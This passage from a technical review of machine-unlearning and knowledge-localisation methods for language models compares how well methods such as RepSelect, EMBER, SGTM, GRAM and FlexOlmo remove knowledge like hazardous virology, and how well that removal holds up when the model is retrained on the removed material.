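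Tracing is still in use. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose MLP layers, pushes the activations for forget data away from their original values, and removes from each update most of what would affect retained knowledge. The paper reports near-complete removal, with general ability falling 1.7% on WMDP and 3.1% on MUSE, another unlearning benchmark.

### Editing where a fact is looked up

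Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that tracing tends to find the wrong stage of recall. When a model reads an athlete's name, early MLP layers add facts about the athlete, such as the sport, to the activations. Guo and colleagues call this fact lookup. Later attention heads and MLPs extract the relevant fact and turn it into the next word. Methods that measure effects on the output favour these later components because they act on the output directly. But blocking extraction leaves the sport in the activations, so the model may still use it to answer a differently worded question.

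To find the lookup stage, they used a dataset of 1,567 athletes from three sports and trained probes to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. They selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8. Probes don't suit facts with many possible answers, so for CounterFact, a more varied dataset, they first identified the components that affected the output directly, then the MLPs that influenced it through those components.

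They then fine-tuned only the selected components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the results with fine-tuning other selections of components. In one task the model had to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport, first with the prompt used in training and then with four sports to choose from.

| Components changed | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
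|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |

After attribution patching, the model seemed to have forgotten everything, but changing the question format showed that it had not. The effect of editing the lookup MLPs carried over to the new format, and this method lowered MMLU scores the least. But the score of 11% suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid the right answer, since guessing among four sports would give about 25%.

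In another task, Guo and colleagues edited models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained each model on the correct sports of half these athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for the lookup edit. Probes showed that this was because the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the causal-tracing edit.

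This is good evidence against editing the extraction stage, but weaker evidence that the lookup stage is worth finding. In the same relearning test, fine-tuning the whole model, all the MLPs or even random components gave results competitive with the lookup edit. On CounterFact, no edited model regained more than 7% accuracy, so the test could hardly distinguish the methods. The lookup stage is also unusually easy to find in a dataset with only three possible answers, and a subject like virology has no such short list.

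### Does the right location matter?

A 2023 study by Hase and colleagues had already given reason for doubt. The editing method they tested scored 99% on average at the layer normally used and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last, even though tracing placed many facts well outside the range of layers usually edited. A successful edit at the traced location is therefore weak evidence that the fact is stored there, unless the researcher also tries editing elsewhere.

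Any such comparison requires knowing where the knowledge really is. In a 2024 study of localisation methods, which *LACUNA* summarises, Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia fine-tuned only chosen neurons on certain passages, so they knew which neurons stored those passages. They did not test unlearning.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested three existing localisation methods, including MemFlex. They used each method to choose a tenth of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the output, then unlearned the TOFU biographies by changing only those vectors. In both of the 7–8-billion-parameter models they tested, this gave a worse balance of forgetting and retention than changing a random tenth.

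To test whether these methods had simply picked the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the retained biographies, then trained it on the forget biographies while letting only a random tenth of the vectors change. They therefore knew exactly which vectors had learned the forget data. They then unlearned it by changing either those vectors or a different random tenth, using four unlearning methods on two models and two measures of success. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference (every p-value was above 0.3). With NPO on the Llama model, for example, the score for the overall trade-off was 0.619 when they changed the vectors that had learned the data and 0.625 when they changed the other tenth.

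Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on a fixed set of parameters. But when they edited elsewhere in the model, the vectors that had learned the biographies did not change, so other vectors must have counteracted them. This suppresses the biographies rather than removing them. The experiment's scores measure outputs, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the biographies back. The experiment therefore shows that edits in many places can stop a model from producing the biographies, but not whether editing the vectors that learned them would make the effect last.

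Boglioni and colleagues also tested this for *LACUNA*. They continued pretraining models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then measured how well the changes made by an unlearning method matched the weights that held the forget data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

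The best existing method, an NPO variant called SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, yet it removed them from the model's answers almost as well as an "oracle" restricted to changing the right weights. The oracle's own score of 0.915 means little because of that restriction. In a more informative test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details, then asked 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for numerical details.

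Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that existing unlearning methods barely change the parameter vectors that encode a concept. Directly deleting those vectors, however, removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

So location seems to matter little for stopping an answer, but somewhat more for keeping it stopped. However, the knowledge in these experiments was planted artificially, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that an ordinary model may have no small set of weights to find. For training that involves sensitive data, they suggest confining memorisation to particular parameters from the start. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) makes the more modest claim that evidence about storage can help in choosing what to update but does not settle the choice.

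### When forgetting Paris weakens Rome

Even an edit in the right layer can change the wrong thing. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting the fact, by forgetting what "capital" means, or by forgetting that a noun often follows "is". In the progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, Sondej and collaborators found that unlearning Paris as the capital of France also weakened Rome as the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. It did not weaken the false completion that Paris is the capital of Italy, and it had very little effect in languages with other alphabets. They guess that the model mostly lost its understanding of the English word "capital" in this context.

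Sondej, Yang and Mahdi later compared the gradients for such facts in a model with 1 billion parameters. The gradients for facts about different capitals were up to 84% similar. The gradient for the fact about Paris was only 7–10% similar to those for other kinds of fact, such as that water contains hydrogen. Much of an unlearning update therefore acts on whatever the model uses to process the type of sentence that states the fact.

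The progress report's remedy, Disruption Masking, checks each weight separately. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss for weight $i$, and $h_i$ the gradient of the ordinary loss on retained text. The update is

$$\Delta\theta_i = \begin{cases} -\eta\, g_i & \text{if } g_i \text{ and } h_i \text{ have the same sign,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A weight changes only if the change is expected to help on retained text too, at least for small steps. If lowering a weight would make "Paris" less likely, as intended, but would also make "Rome" less likely, the weight stays as it is.

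The researchers combined this rule with meta-learning, in which a copy of the model keeps relearning the forget data, and called the result MUDMAN. The relearning brings hidden knowledge back into use, so gradients can act on it and unlearning can continue. MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, the best earlier method in their comparison. The researchers also list many methods that failed, including switching off neurons that were active on forget data but not on retained data. In the discussion below the report, a reader objected that accuracy on WMDP had fallen surprisingly little. The researchers agreed and attributed this mainly to edits that were still not selective enough.

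Part of the problem is that the retained examples never match the damage exactly. In a follow-up test, Sondej and colleagues used the fact about Rome to decide which weights to protect, and found that the mask did not prevent all damage to the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A weight's gradient is a sum of products of an incoming activation and an outgoing gradient, so damage runs along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, and checking weights individually misses much of it. Filtering whole rows and columns instead cut the damage from 33% of the intended forgetting to 5%.

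### RepSelect

RepSelect extends this idea from rows and columns to any direction in the activations. It relies on principal components, which are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method has four steps:

1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget data, so that the model fully expresses the unwanted knowledge or behaviour.
2. With the adapter active, add up the unlearning gradients of each MLP weight matrix over the forget data.
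3. Find the strongest 512 directions in this total and shrink the gradient along them.
4. Apply the result to the weights as a single update and discard the adapter.

For an activation $a$, with directions $v_i$ of strength $\lambda_i$, the shrinking step is

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i .$$

The method leaves the weakest of the 512 directions unchanged and shrinks a direction ten times as strong to a tenth of its size. It treats the outgoing gradients the same way.

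The proposed explanation is that the strongest directions represent general content. For hazardous biology, they correspond to words like "virus", "RNA" and "the", while weaker directions respond to details of particular strains. When Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on hazardous text, 34% of the change they analysed lay in the top 50 directions, compared with 33–41% for existing unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. Existing methods therefore change largely the same directions that an attacker's training would restore.

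Their measurements support only part of this account. Activations on forget text vary about four times as much as those on retained text along the strongest directions, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the weakest. The weak directions are therefore less specific to the forget data. They are safer to edit because activations on retained text vary little along them in absolute terms. The variant that Sondej and colleagues now recommend is consistent with this explanation, since it uses retained text to choose which directions to protect.

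The researchers compared RepSelect with five existing methods on three models, one of them a mixture of experts, using five datasets that covered dangerous knowledge, facts about real people, sycophancy and animal abuse. They stopped every method at the same small amount of disruption to ordinary text, then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on related forget data that did not include the test questions. After this fine-tuning, the remaining reduction in answer probability was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best existing method. On hazardous biology, RepSelect cut the average probability per token that the Llama model gave to correct answers from 0.160 to 0.017, and fine-tuning raised it only to 0.033. Attacks that used knowledge of the method to target the same weak directions did worse than plain fine-tuning.

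It did much less well on behaviour. The Llama model's probability of responses that encouraged animal abuse fell from 0.156 to 0.128, but fine-tuning raised it to 0.178, higher than in the original model. Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions per token compound, so a 13% reduction per token leaves a 50-token answer with only about 0.1% of its original probability. That makes a particular answer unlikely, but there are many ways to word harmful advice.

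*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) applies a similar idea to sparse-autoencoder features, scoring each by how specific it is to the target. Higher-scoring features gave better results on average, but the score did not reliably rank individual features.

### Editing the token embeddings

Nearly all this work edits MLPs. But before a token reaches the first MLP, the model looks up its embedding, a vector that represents the token and may itself hold knowledge. The embedding of "Hogwarts", for example, probably already contains some information about Harry Potter. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that knowledge left in embeddings helps models relearn, and built a method called EMBER to remove it.

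EMBER starts from 300 sentences about a concept and 300 neutral ones. It breaks the embeddings of their tokens into shared features, each limited to a small set of tokens. A feature counts as part of the concept if it is much stronger in tokens found only in the concept's sentences than in those found only in the neutral ones, and if a language model agrees that its tokens fit. If $Y_{i,t}$ is the strength of feature $z_i$ in token $t$, and $C$ the set of concept features, the edit is

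$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i\in C} Y_{i,t}\, z_i .$$

With $\delta = 1$, this subtracts exactly the estimated contribution of the concept. Subtracting more often works better.

Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to cannabis, on two models. The original Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.4% of four-choice questions about them correctly. EMBER alone cut this to 45.8%, whereas random noise of similar size in the same embeddings left it at 76.9%, so the direction of the edit matters. EMBER made a larger difference in relearning tests. After fine-tuning on a few paragraphs about the concept, accuracy returned to 70% with RMU alone but only to 47% with RMU and EMBER together. EMBER worked best when paired with an MLP edit that uses a related method of finding features. Accuracy was 29.1% after the combined edits and 35% after relearning.

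That combination also lowered accuracy on neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels, from 92.4% to 76.4%, though the MLP edit alone lowered it slightly more. EMBER changes at most 174 tokens per concept on Llama, and the worst effects fall on tokens closely tied to the concept. With Valentine's Day as the target, the model could still describe the scent of a rose but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. With Harry Potter as the target, a Gemma model could still discuss Prince Harry. The edits cover only English tokens, so the same concept may remain accessible in other languages. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, an attacker might be able to copy the unedited output version back.

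### How far the edits meet the isolation test

The isolation test first requires the edited model to match one that never saw the forget data, but few of these experiments include such a reference model. Lee and colleagues made one by fine-tuning a model on only the retained biographies. TOFU's measure of forgetting is the logarithm of a p-value, which falls as the unlearned model's answers become easier to tell from the reference's. While the models kept 95% of their general ability, the best average score was −8.56, achieved by an edit in exactly the right place, and that model was still easy to distinguish from the reference. RepSelect may lower scores too far. When the prompt included five sample questions with answers, its Llama model scored 0.001 on hazardous biology, compared with 0.517 for the original. A model that had never read the material would probably score higher by guessing.

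RepSelect comes closest to preserving the knowledge meant to be kept, with MMLU scores within 1–2% of the original model's. But an average over many subjects can hide losses in those close to the target, as it did for introductory virology in the WMDP paper. Guo and colleagues' lookup edit kept 99.5% accuracy on the other athletes, but on a much simpler task.

RepSelect and EMBER clearly resist relearning better than earlier methods. Both experiments compare the edited model only with the original model and with other edits, so neither shows whether the knowledge returns faster than a model without that knowledge would learn it. The rise from 0.017 to 0.033 might be new learning or the return of hidden knowledge.

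None of these methods can meet the restoration condition, because none leaves a component that holds the knowledge. A developer could save the difference between the old and new weights and add it back later, but that difference records the edit and is useless without the rest of the model. To serve the full knowledge to approved users, the developer would still have to keep the original weights or a way to reconstruct them.

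## Reserving parameters for labelled data during pretraining

A developer can decide before training where a model will store certain knowledge, instead of searching for it in the finished model. If the training program lets texts about viruses change only certain weights, the other weights can't learn anything directly from those texts, and the developer knows in advance which weights to delete.

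The drawback is that the developer has to choose the subject in advance, label at least some of the texts about it, and train the whole model from scratch.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, turned the idea into a general method. A training program computes gradients backwards, starting from the loss and working through the network towards the input. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a chosen weight $\alpha$ at each step:

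$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $v$ is any value inside the network, the sum runs over the values $u$ computed directly from it, and the tilde marks a routed gradient. The researcher sets the weights separately for each example or token. If all the weights equal 1, this is ordinary training. If a weight is 0, no gradient passes along that path, so the example doesn't update any parameters through it. The prediction still uses the whole network.

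Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and, whenever the next token was "California", let the gradient pass through only one dimension of the activations in the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the gradient had been restricted only for "California". This tendency of a reserved part to attract related material is called absorption, and it matters when labels are incomplete.

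Expand, Route, Ablate is an unlearning procedure that was tested on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget data was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data.

1. **Expand.** Add 64 new neurons to each of the first five MLP layers.
2. **Route.** Train from scratch. On tokens typical of the forget stories, the new neurons learn normally, while the original parts of those layers learn at a reduced or even negative rate. For "tree" the multiplier was −0.75, which pushed the original parts away from predicting the word. For "bird", which is common in tree stories but also appears elsewhere, it was closer to normal.
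3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then repair the damage with a few steps of training on 64 retained stories.

Without routing, deleting the added neurons hardly changed the model, so the routing did have an effect. But with routing, deleting them also made the model worse at the stories it was meant to retain, and the decline grew with the amount of data routed.

Sample stories show the problem more clearly than the losses do. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the reference model, retrained without the forget stories, wrote fluently about a shiny character named Bob who goes to buy thread, but showed no knowledge of oak trees. The ablated model wrote broken sentences such as "The squirrels sat squirrels on the branch". It had apparently kept the link between oak trees and squirrels but lost some of its grammar. These are only a few samples, but in them the ablated model does the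 opposite of what the reference model does.

Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the biology texts that accompany WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short period of training on web text to repair the model, and some retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. It is encouraging that the biology was harder to restore, but the initial damage on web text shows that the neurons clearly held much more than virology. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on which tokens they route, where they route them, and with what weights.

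### Three kinds of batch

Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, is a simpler and stricter version. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every block, and it treats each batch of training data according to its label:

- **Forget data.** The whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- **Retained data.** The program sets the reserved weights to zero before the prediction, so the rest of the network has to manage without them. Only the rest changes.
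- **Unlabelled data.** The whole network makes the prediction and all of it changes, as in ordinary training.

The rule for retained data guards against co-adaptation by regularly training the kept weights to work without the weights that will be removed. It applies to only a small part of the data. In the experiments below, Shilov and colleagues labelled 10–25% of the retained data as such and treated the rest as unlabelled.

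SGTM also differs from the original method in what it masks. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, whereas SGTM masks the gradients of parameters. The difference is easiest to see in a single MLP, with neurons $h=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ and output $y=W_{\text{out}}h$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{out}}} = g\,h^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W_{\text{out}}^\top g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W_{\text{in}}^\top\!\left(\sigma'(W_{\text{in}}x)\odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right),$$

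where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose that on forget data the program sets $\partial L/\partial h$ to zero for every neuron outside the reserved group. The incoming weights of those neurons stop learning, as intended. But the first expression doesn't contain $\partial L/\partial h$, so their outgoing weights go on learning from the forget data, and the developer will keep those weights. The last expression does contain it. Earlier layers therefore receive a gradient computed as if nearly all the neurons above them didn't respond to their input, which distorts what they learn.

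SGTM avoids both problems by computing every gradient normally and discarding those for kept weights just before the update. When Shilov and colleagues compared variants on the same task, they found that at a given level of general ability, the original method removed knowledge about as well as simple filtering, but the model learned far more slowly. Letting forget data change the outgoing weights preserved slightly more general knowledge at the end of training but gave a worse trade-off overall.

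### Removing Spanish and biology

Ruining a model can also raise its loss on forget data, so Shilov and colleagues plotted this loss against the loss on retained data throughout training and compared methods at equal retained-data loss. Ablation can also leave some tokens with extremely low probabilities. To correct this, they trained one offset for each token in the vocabulary before measuring loss, which repairs such errors without giving the model new knowledge of how words fit together.

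The first test used children's stories in English and a Spanish translation of them, 1.2 billion tokens in total. The model had 64 million parameters, and SGTM reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each block for Spanish. With 1% of the Spanish text left unlabelled, ablating these parameters made the model almost as bad at predicting Spanish as a model that had never seen any. A model trained without the labelled 99% of the Spanish text predicted Spanish better. The SGTM model was somewhat worse than this filtered model at predicting English, about as good as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through training. At equal English loss, though, the SGTM model always had the higher Spanish loss.

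Biology and medicine are harder to separate than two languages, because they share far more words. For the second test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to identify biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They reserved 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each of 16 blocks, or about 4.2 million weights (1.7% of the model).

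SGTM was compared with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which were likely to contain more biology. The table converts each model's loss into the share of training compute at which an ordinary, unfiltered model would have reached the same loss.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
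|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% |
| SGTM after ablation | 1% | 62% |

The strict filter removed most of the knowledge of neighbouring subjects but hardly any more biology than the weak filter. SGTM removed the most biology and, by this measure, kept nearly twice as much knowledge of neighbouring subjects as the strict filter, though it lost a little general knowledge. The pattern was similar when the researchers repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare.

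Shilov and colleagues attribute SGTM's advantage to biology scattered through articles with other labels, which a filter leaves in place and SGTM partly confines to the reserved weights. This is plausible, but the 1% figure looks a little too good. The SGTM model was trained on the medical articles, which should help it predict some biology, yet it predicted biology worse than the strictly filtered model, which was trained on neither medicine nor biology. The researchers checked that the extra loss was spread over many tokens rather than caused by a few extreme errors, but a broad rise in loss could still mean that SGTM damaged knowledge a model trained without biology would have. The difference between 1% and 4% is therefore weak evidence that SGTM comes closer to the retrained reference. The much larger difference in neighbouring subjects is better evidence that SGTM is more selective than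 the strict filter.

### When the reserved weights hold very little

Isolation also requires that putting the component back restores the knowledge. The standard version of SGTM does this badly. Ablation gave Shilov and colleagues a model without biology, but even before ablation, with every weight in place, their Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training.

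This isn't very surprising, because biology articles could not change the token embeddings or any other weights outside the few reserved ones, so the model had to store almost everything specific to biology there. When the researchers reserved 256 neurons per block and let biology articles also change the embeddings and the MLPs' outgoing weights, the complete model matched an ordinary model 70% of the way through training. After ablation, it matched one 12% of the way through, compared with 5% for the weak filter. These changes helped the model learn biology, but they also let more of that knowledge into the weights that remain after ablation.

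### GRAM: one module for each domain

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give equal importance to the complete model and the ablated one. They want a developer to be able to give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a model with knowledge of virology, and everyone else the same model without it. Filtering the training data can do this, but it requires a separate training run for each combination of permitted subjects. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), is meant to produce a model for every combination from one run.

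GRAM adds several small MLPs, one for each restricted domain, beside the large core MLP in every block. The block's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is switched on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. During training, the label on the data decides which modules are on, and after training the developer decides.

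On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but updates the general weights (the core MLPs, attention and embeddings) only with probability $p$. On a batch of general text, training always updates the general weights. With probability $q$, it also switches on and updates one randomly chosen module, so that general ability doesn't depend too much on which modules are present.

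Both probabilities involve compromises, which Roland and colleagues measured with a quantity they call the compute ratio. Let $s(\ell)$ be the number of training steps after which an ordinary model trained on all the data reached loss $\ell$ on a given domain, read off a fitted curve. Then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\text{loss of the model being tested})}{s(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}.$$

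A ratio of 0.5 means that the tested model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. The measure makes small differences in loss look large. For example, if loss fell with the tenth root of the number of steps, a loss 5% above the ordinary model's would give a ratio of 0.61. Under this measure, the right target for a removed domain is whatever a filtered model scores, not the 0 that Roland and colleagues describe as the ideal.

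They first trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million synthetic children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each got a module. The other 44 formed the core data. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the core alone and four on the core plus one topic each. They also trained a filtered model and then fine-tuned it on each topic, either with a LoRA adapter or by changing all the weights of a separate copy. Finally, they tried MaxEnt, which edits a finished model to make its predictions on the data to be forgotten as uncertain as possible.

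| Method | Core topics | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned copies of a filtered model | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

GRAM is closest to filtering on both kept and removed topics, and second closest, after MaxEnt, on core topics. The two fine-tuning methods score low on removed topics, but this isn't an advantage because their models are also weaker on core topics.

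In one sample, a boy named Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, and a model trained on data without alien stories also wrote about a robot. GRAM remained coherent without its module, unlike Cloud and colleagues' ablated model.

Freezing the general weights completely didn't give the best match to filtering. With $p=0$, the removed topics scored 0.69, well below the 0.78 of the filtered models, and the core score was only 0.90. With $p=1$, the core score rose to 0.97, but the score on removed topics also rose, to 0.89. The main experiment used $p=0.3$. GRAM therefore deliberately lets some forget data update the weights that stay, so its isolation is measured rather than guaranteed. The other setting, $q$, affected how the core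 worked with the modules. With $q=0$, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module switched on. With $q=1$, it came to depend on the modules and scored 0.79 when they were all removed.

### Four dual-use domains

The larger experiment used models with 800 million parameters and more realistic data. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web text, general scientific papers and code. The restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each contributed about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Including general papers in the core was sensible, because otherwise the modules might have scored well just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

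Each module had 49 million parameters. Averaged over five configurations (no restricted domain, or one of the four), GRAM roughly matched separately filtered models on general text, domains it kept and domains it removed. GRAM used as much training compute as one ordinary model, while filtering used as much as five. MaxEnt also appeared to remove the domains, but fine-tuning mostly reversed its effect.

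The match on kept domains is partly due to tuning. At this size, the way Roland and colleagues batched updates weakened the modules' learning. They compensated by sampling the restricted data three or four times as often, partly to bring the results close to filtering. This doesn't affect the main point about removal.

GRAM does much better than the standard version of SGTM when the removed component is restored. Roland and colleagues multiplied the virology module's output by a number that they gradually raised from 0 to 1. The virology score rose steadily to about 0.98 with the module fully on, while the score on general text stayed flat. They also looked at individual sentences, including one about a dormant herpes virus. Switching the module off made words like "latency", "expression" and "viral" harder to predict in that sentence but did not affect ordinary words. The scaling experiment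 is the stronger evidence because they chose the sentences as illustrations.

All of these measurements are losses on text. The models were too small to test usefully for dangerous abilities, and nobody yet knows whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a July 2026 blog post, Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and note that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models.

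### Adapters on a filtered model

The LoRA baseline trains a general model with all the restricted data left out, freezes it, and then trains one adapter for each domain on a mixture of that domain and general text. Removing every adapter gives back exactly the filtered model. If the labels are right, that model was never trained on the restricted data, so it has no residue to remove. GRAM doesn't have this guarantee, so it has to show by experiment that removal works.

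In the 800-million-parameter test, Roland and colleagues found that LoRA did about as well as GRAM on every main measure when it had the same training compute and its adapters were the same size as GRAM's modules. With an adapter fully on, the virology score was about 0.95, nearly as high as GRAM's 0.98. Developers also already know how to train and serve adapters, whereas GRAM would complicate the most expensive part of training.

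This may not hold everywhere. Each domain had little data and the models saw it in a short final phase, which suits a small adapter. With far more domain data, an adapter might be too small to hold what the model needs to learn. LoRA was also clearly worse than GRAM on the core topics in the story experiment.

The type of module seems to matter very little. In a separate test with 100-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues used LoRA adapters as the modules in GRAM, and small MLPs as the add-ons to a filtered model. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the type of module. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in whether the general weights and the modules learn together or one after the other.

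This difference shows when several modules are active at once, as they would be for a user cleared for both virology and cybersecurity. With GRAM, the virology score was the same with all four modules active as with only the virology module, even though the model had never trained on labelled data with all four active. With LoRA, adding all four adapters together lowered the scores in every category. One training run with four GRAM modules thus gives sixteen usable combinations, while four LoRA adapters reliably give only five (the base model alone or with any one adapter).

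Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for the difference. GRAM may benefit from sometimes switching on a random module during general training, which teaches the core to tolerate additions to its output. Each adapter, by contrast, learns to correct the frozen model with no other adapter active. A developer could train extra adapters for the most common combinations, so the difference may not matter much when there are only a few user groups. GRAM also clearly beat LoRA when half of the labels were missing.

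### A separate expert for each source

GRAM and SGTM give the restricted domains a small share of the network. The older *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) instead replaced each MLP with eight full-sized experts, one for every domain in the training data, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. During training, every token in a document goes to the expert for that document's domain. At test time, the model can estimate from the preceding text how likely each domain is and mix the experts accordingly.

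To remove a source, the developer switches off its expert. Gururangan and colleagues compared the result with a model retrained with old books from Project Gutenberg in place of that source, a comparison that many later papers omit. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

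| Source tested | Expert on | Expert off | Retrained without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, switching off an expert moves the model about five-sixths of the way to one retrained without that expert's data. For medical papers it moves only two-thirds of the way. The remaining medical knowledge is presumably in the attention layers and embeddings, which all eight sources trained together. Gururangan and colleagues say explicitly that removing an expert therefore doesn't guarantee forgetting. For news, removal went too far, and the model did worse than one that had never seen the articles. This is probably because the deleted expert also held general knowledge of news writing that the retrained model learned from other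 sources.

Experts of equal size are also better suited to sources of similar size. In the story experiment, Roland and colleagues found that a DEMix model scored 0.25 on core topics and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. They argue that each expert must relearn basic English from its own small share of the data, and that an always-active core like GRAM's avoids this. That is plausible for the four small topics, but it doesn't explain the poor score on the core, whose expert saw most of the stories. DEMix might therefore do better with more careful tuning.

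*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) freezes the shared layers, which closes the gap they left in DEMix. The method is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert beside the original one in every block. The owner trains only the new expert and a vector that determines when the router uses it. Attention, embeddings and the original public expert stay fixed. All the experts are then collected into one model, and their vectors are stacked to form the router.

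Keeping the public expert in place during training is essential because the separately trained experts then all learn to work with the same component. A version with four experts averaged 46.7 over 24 tasks with this arrangement and 38.8 without it. A conventional mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. When compute is plentiful, separate training therefore gives modestly lower scores than joint training.

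When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from the full model, which has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. More importantly, the removal is close to exact. Only the expert and its routing vector learned from the owner's data, so developers don't have to rely on test scores to judge whether the data's influence is gone. The removal is slightly less exact if developers take the optional step of improving the router by tuning all the vectors together. They do this on public texts selected to resemble each owner's data, so the selection depends on the private data. Anyone who needs a strict guarantee would have to skip that step or repeat it after each removal.

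The guarantee applies to a source of data rather than a subject. If a newspaper withdraws, its articles stop influencing the model, but the model keeps any facts that also appear in the public data. This is suitable for copyright or licensing claims, but of limited use against dangerous biology, which may be spread over many sources. Each full-sized expert also adds about 4 billion parameters, which is manageable for seven data owners but impractical for the thousands of separate publishers, authors and websites behind an ordinary training set.

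## Sharing a backbone and giving each source its own neurons

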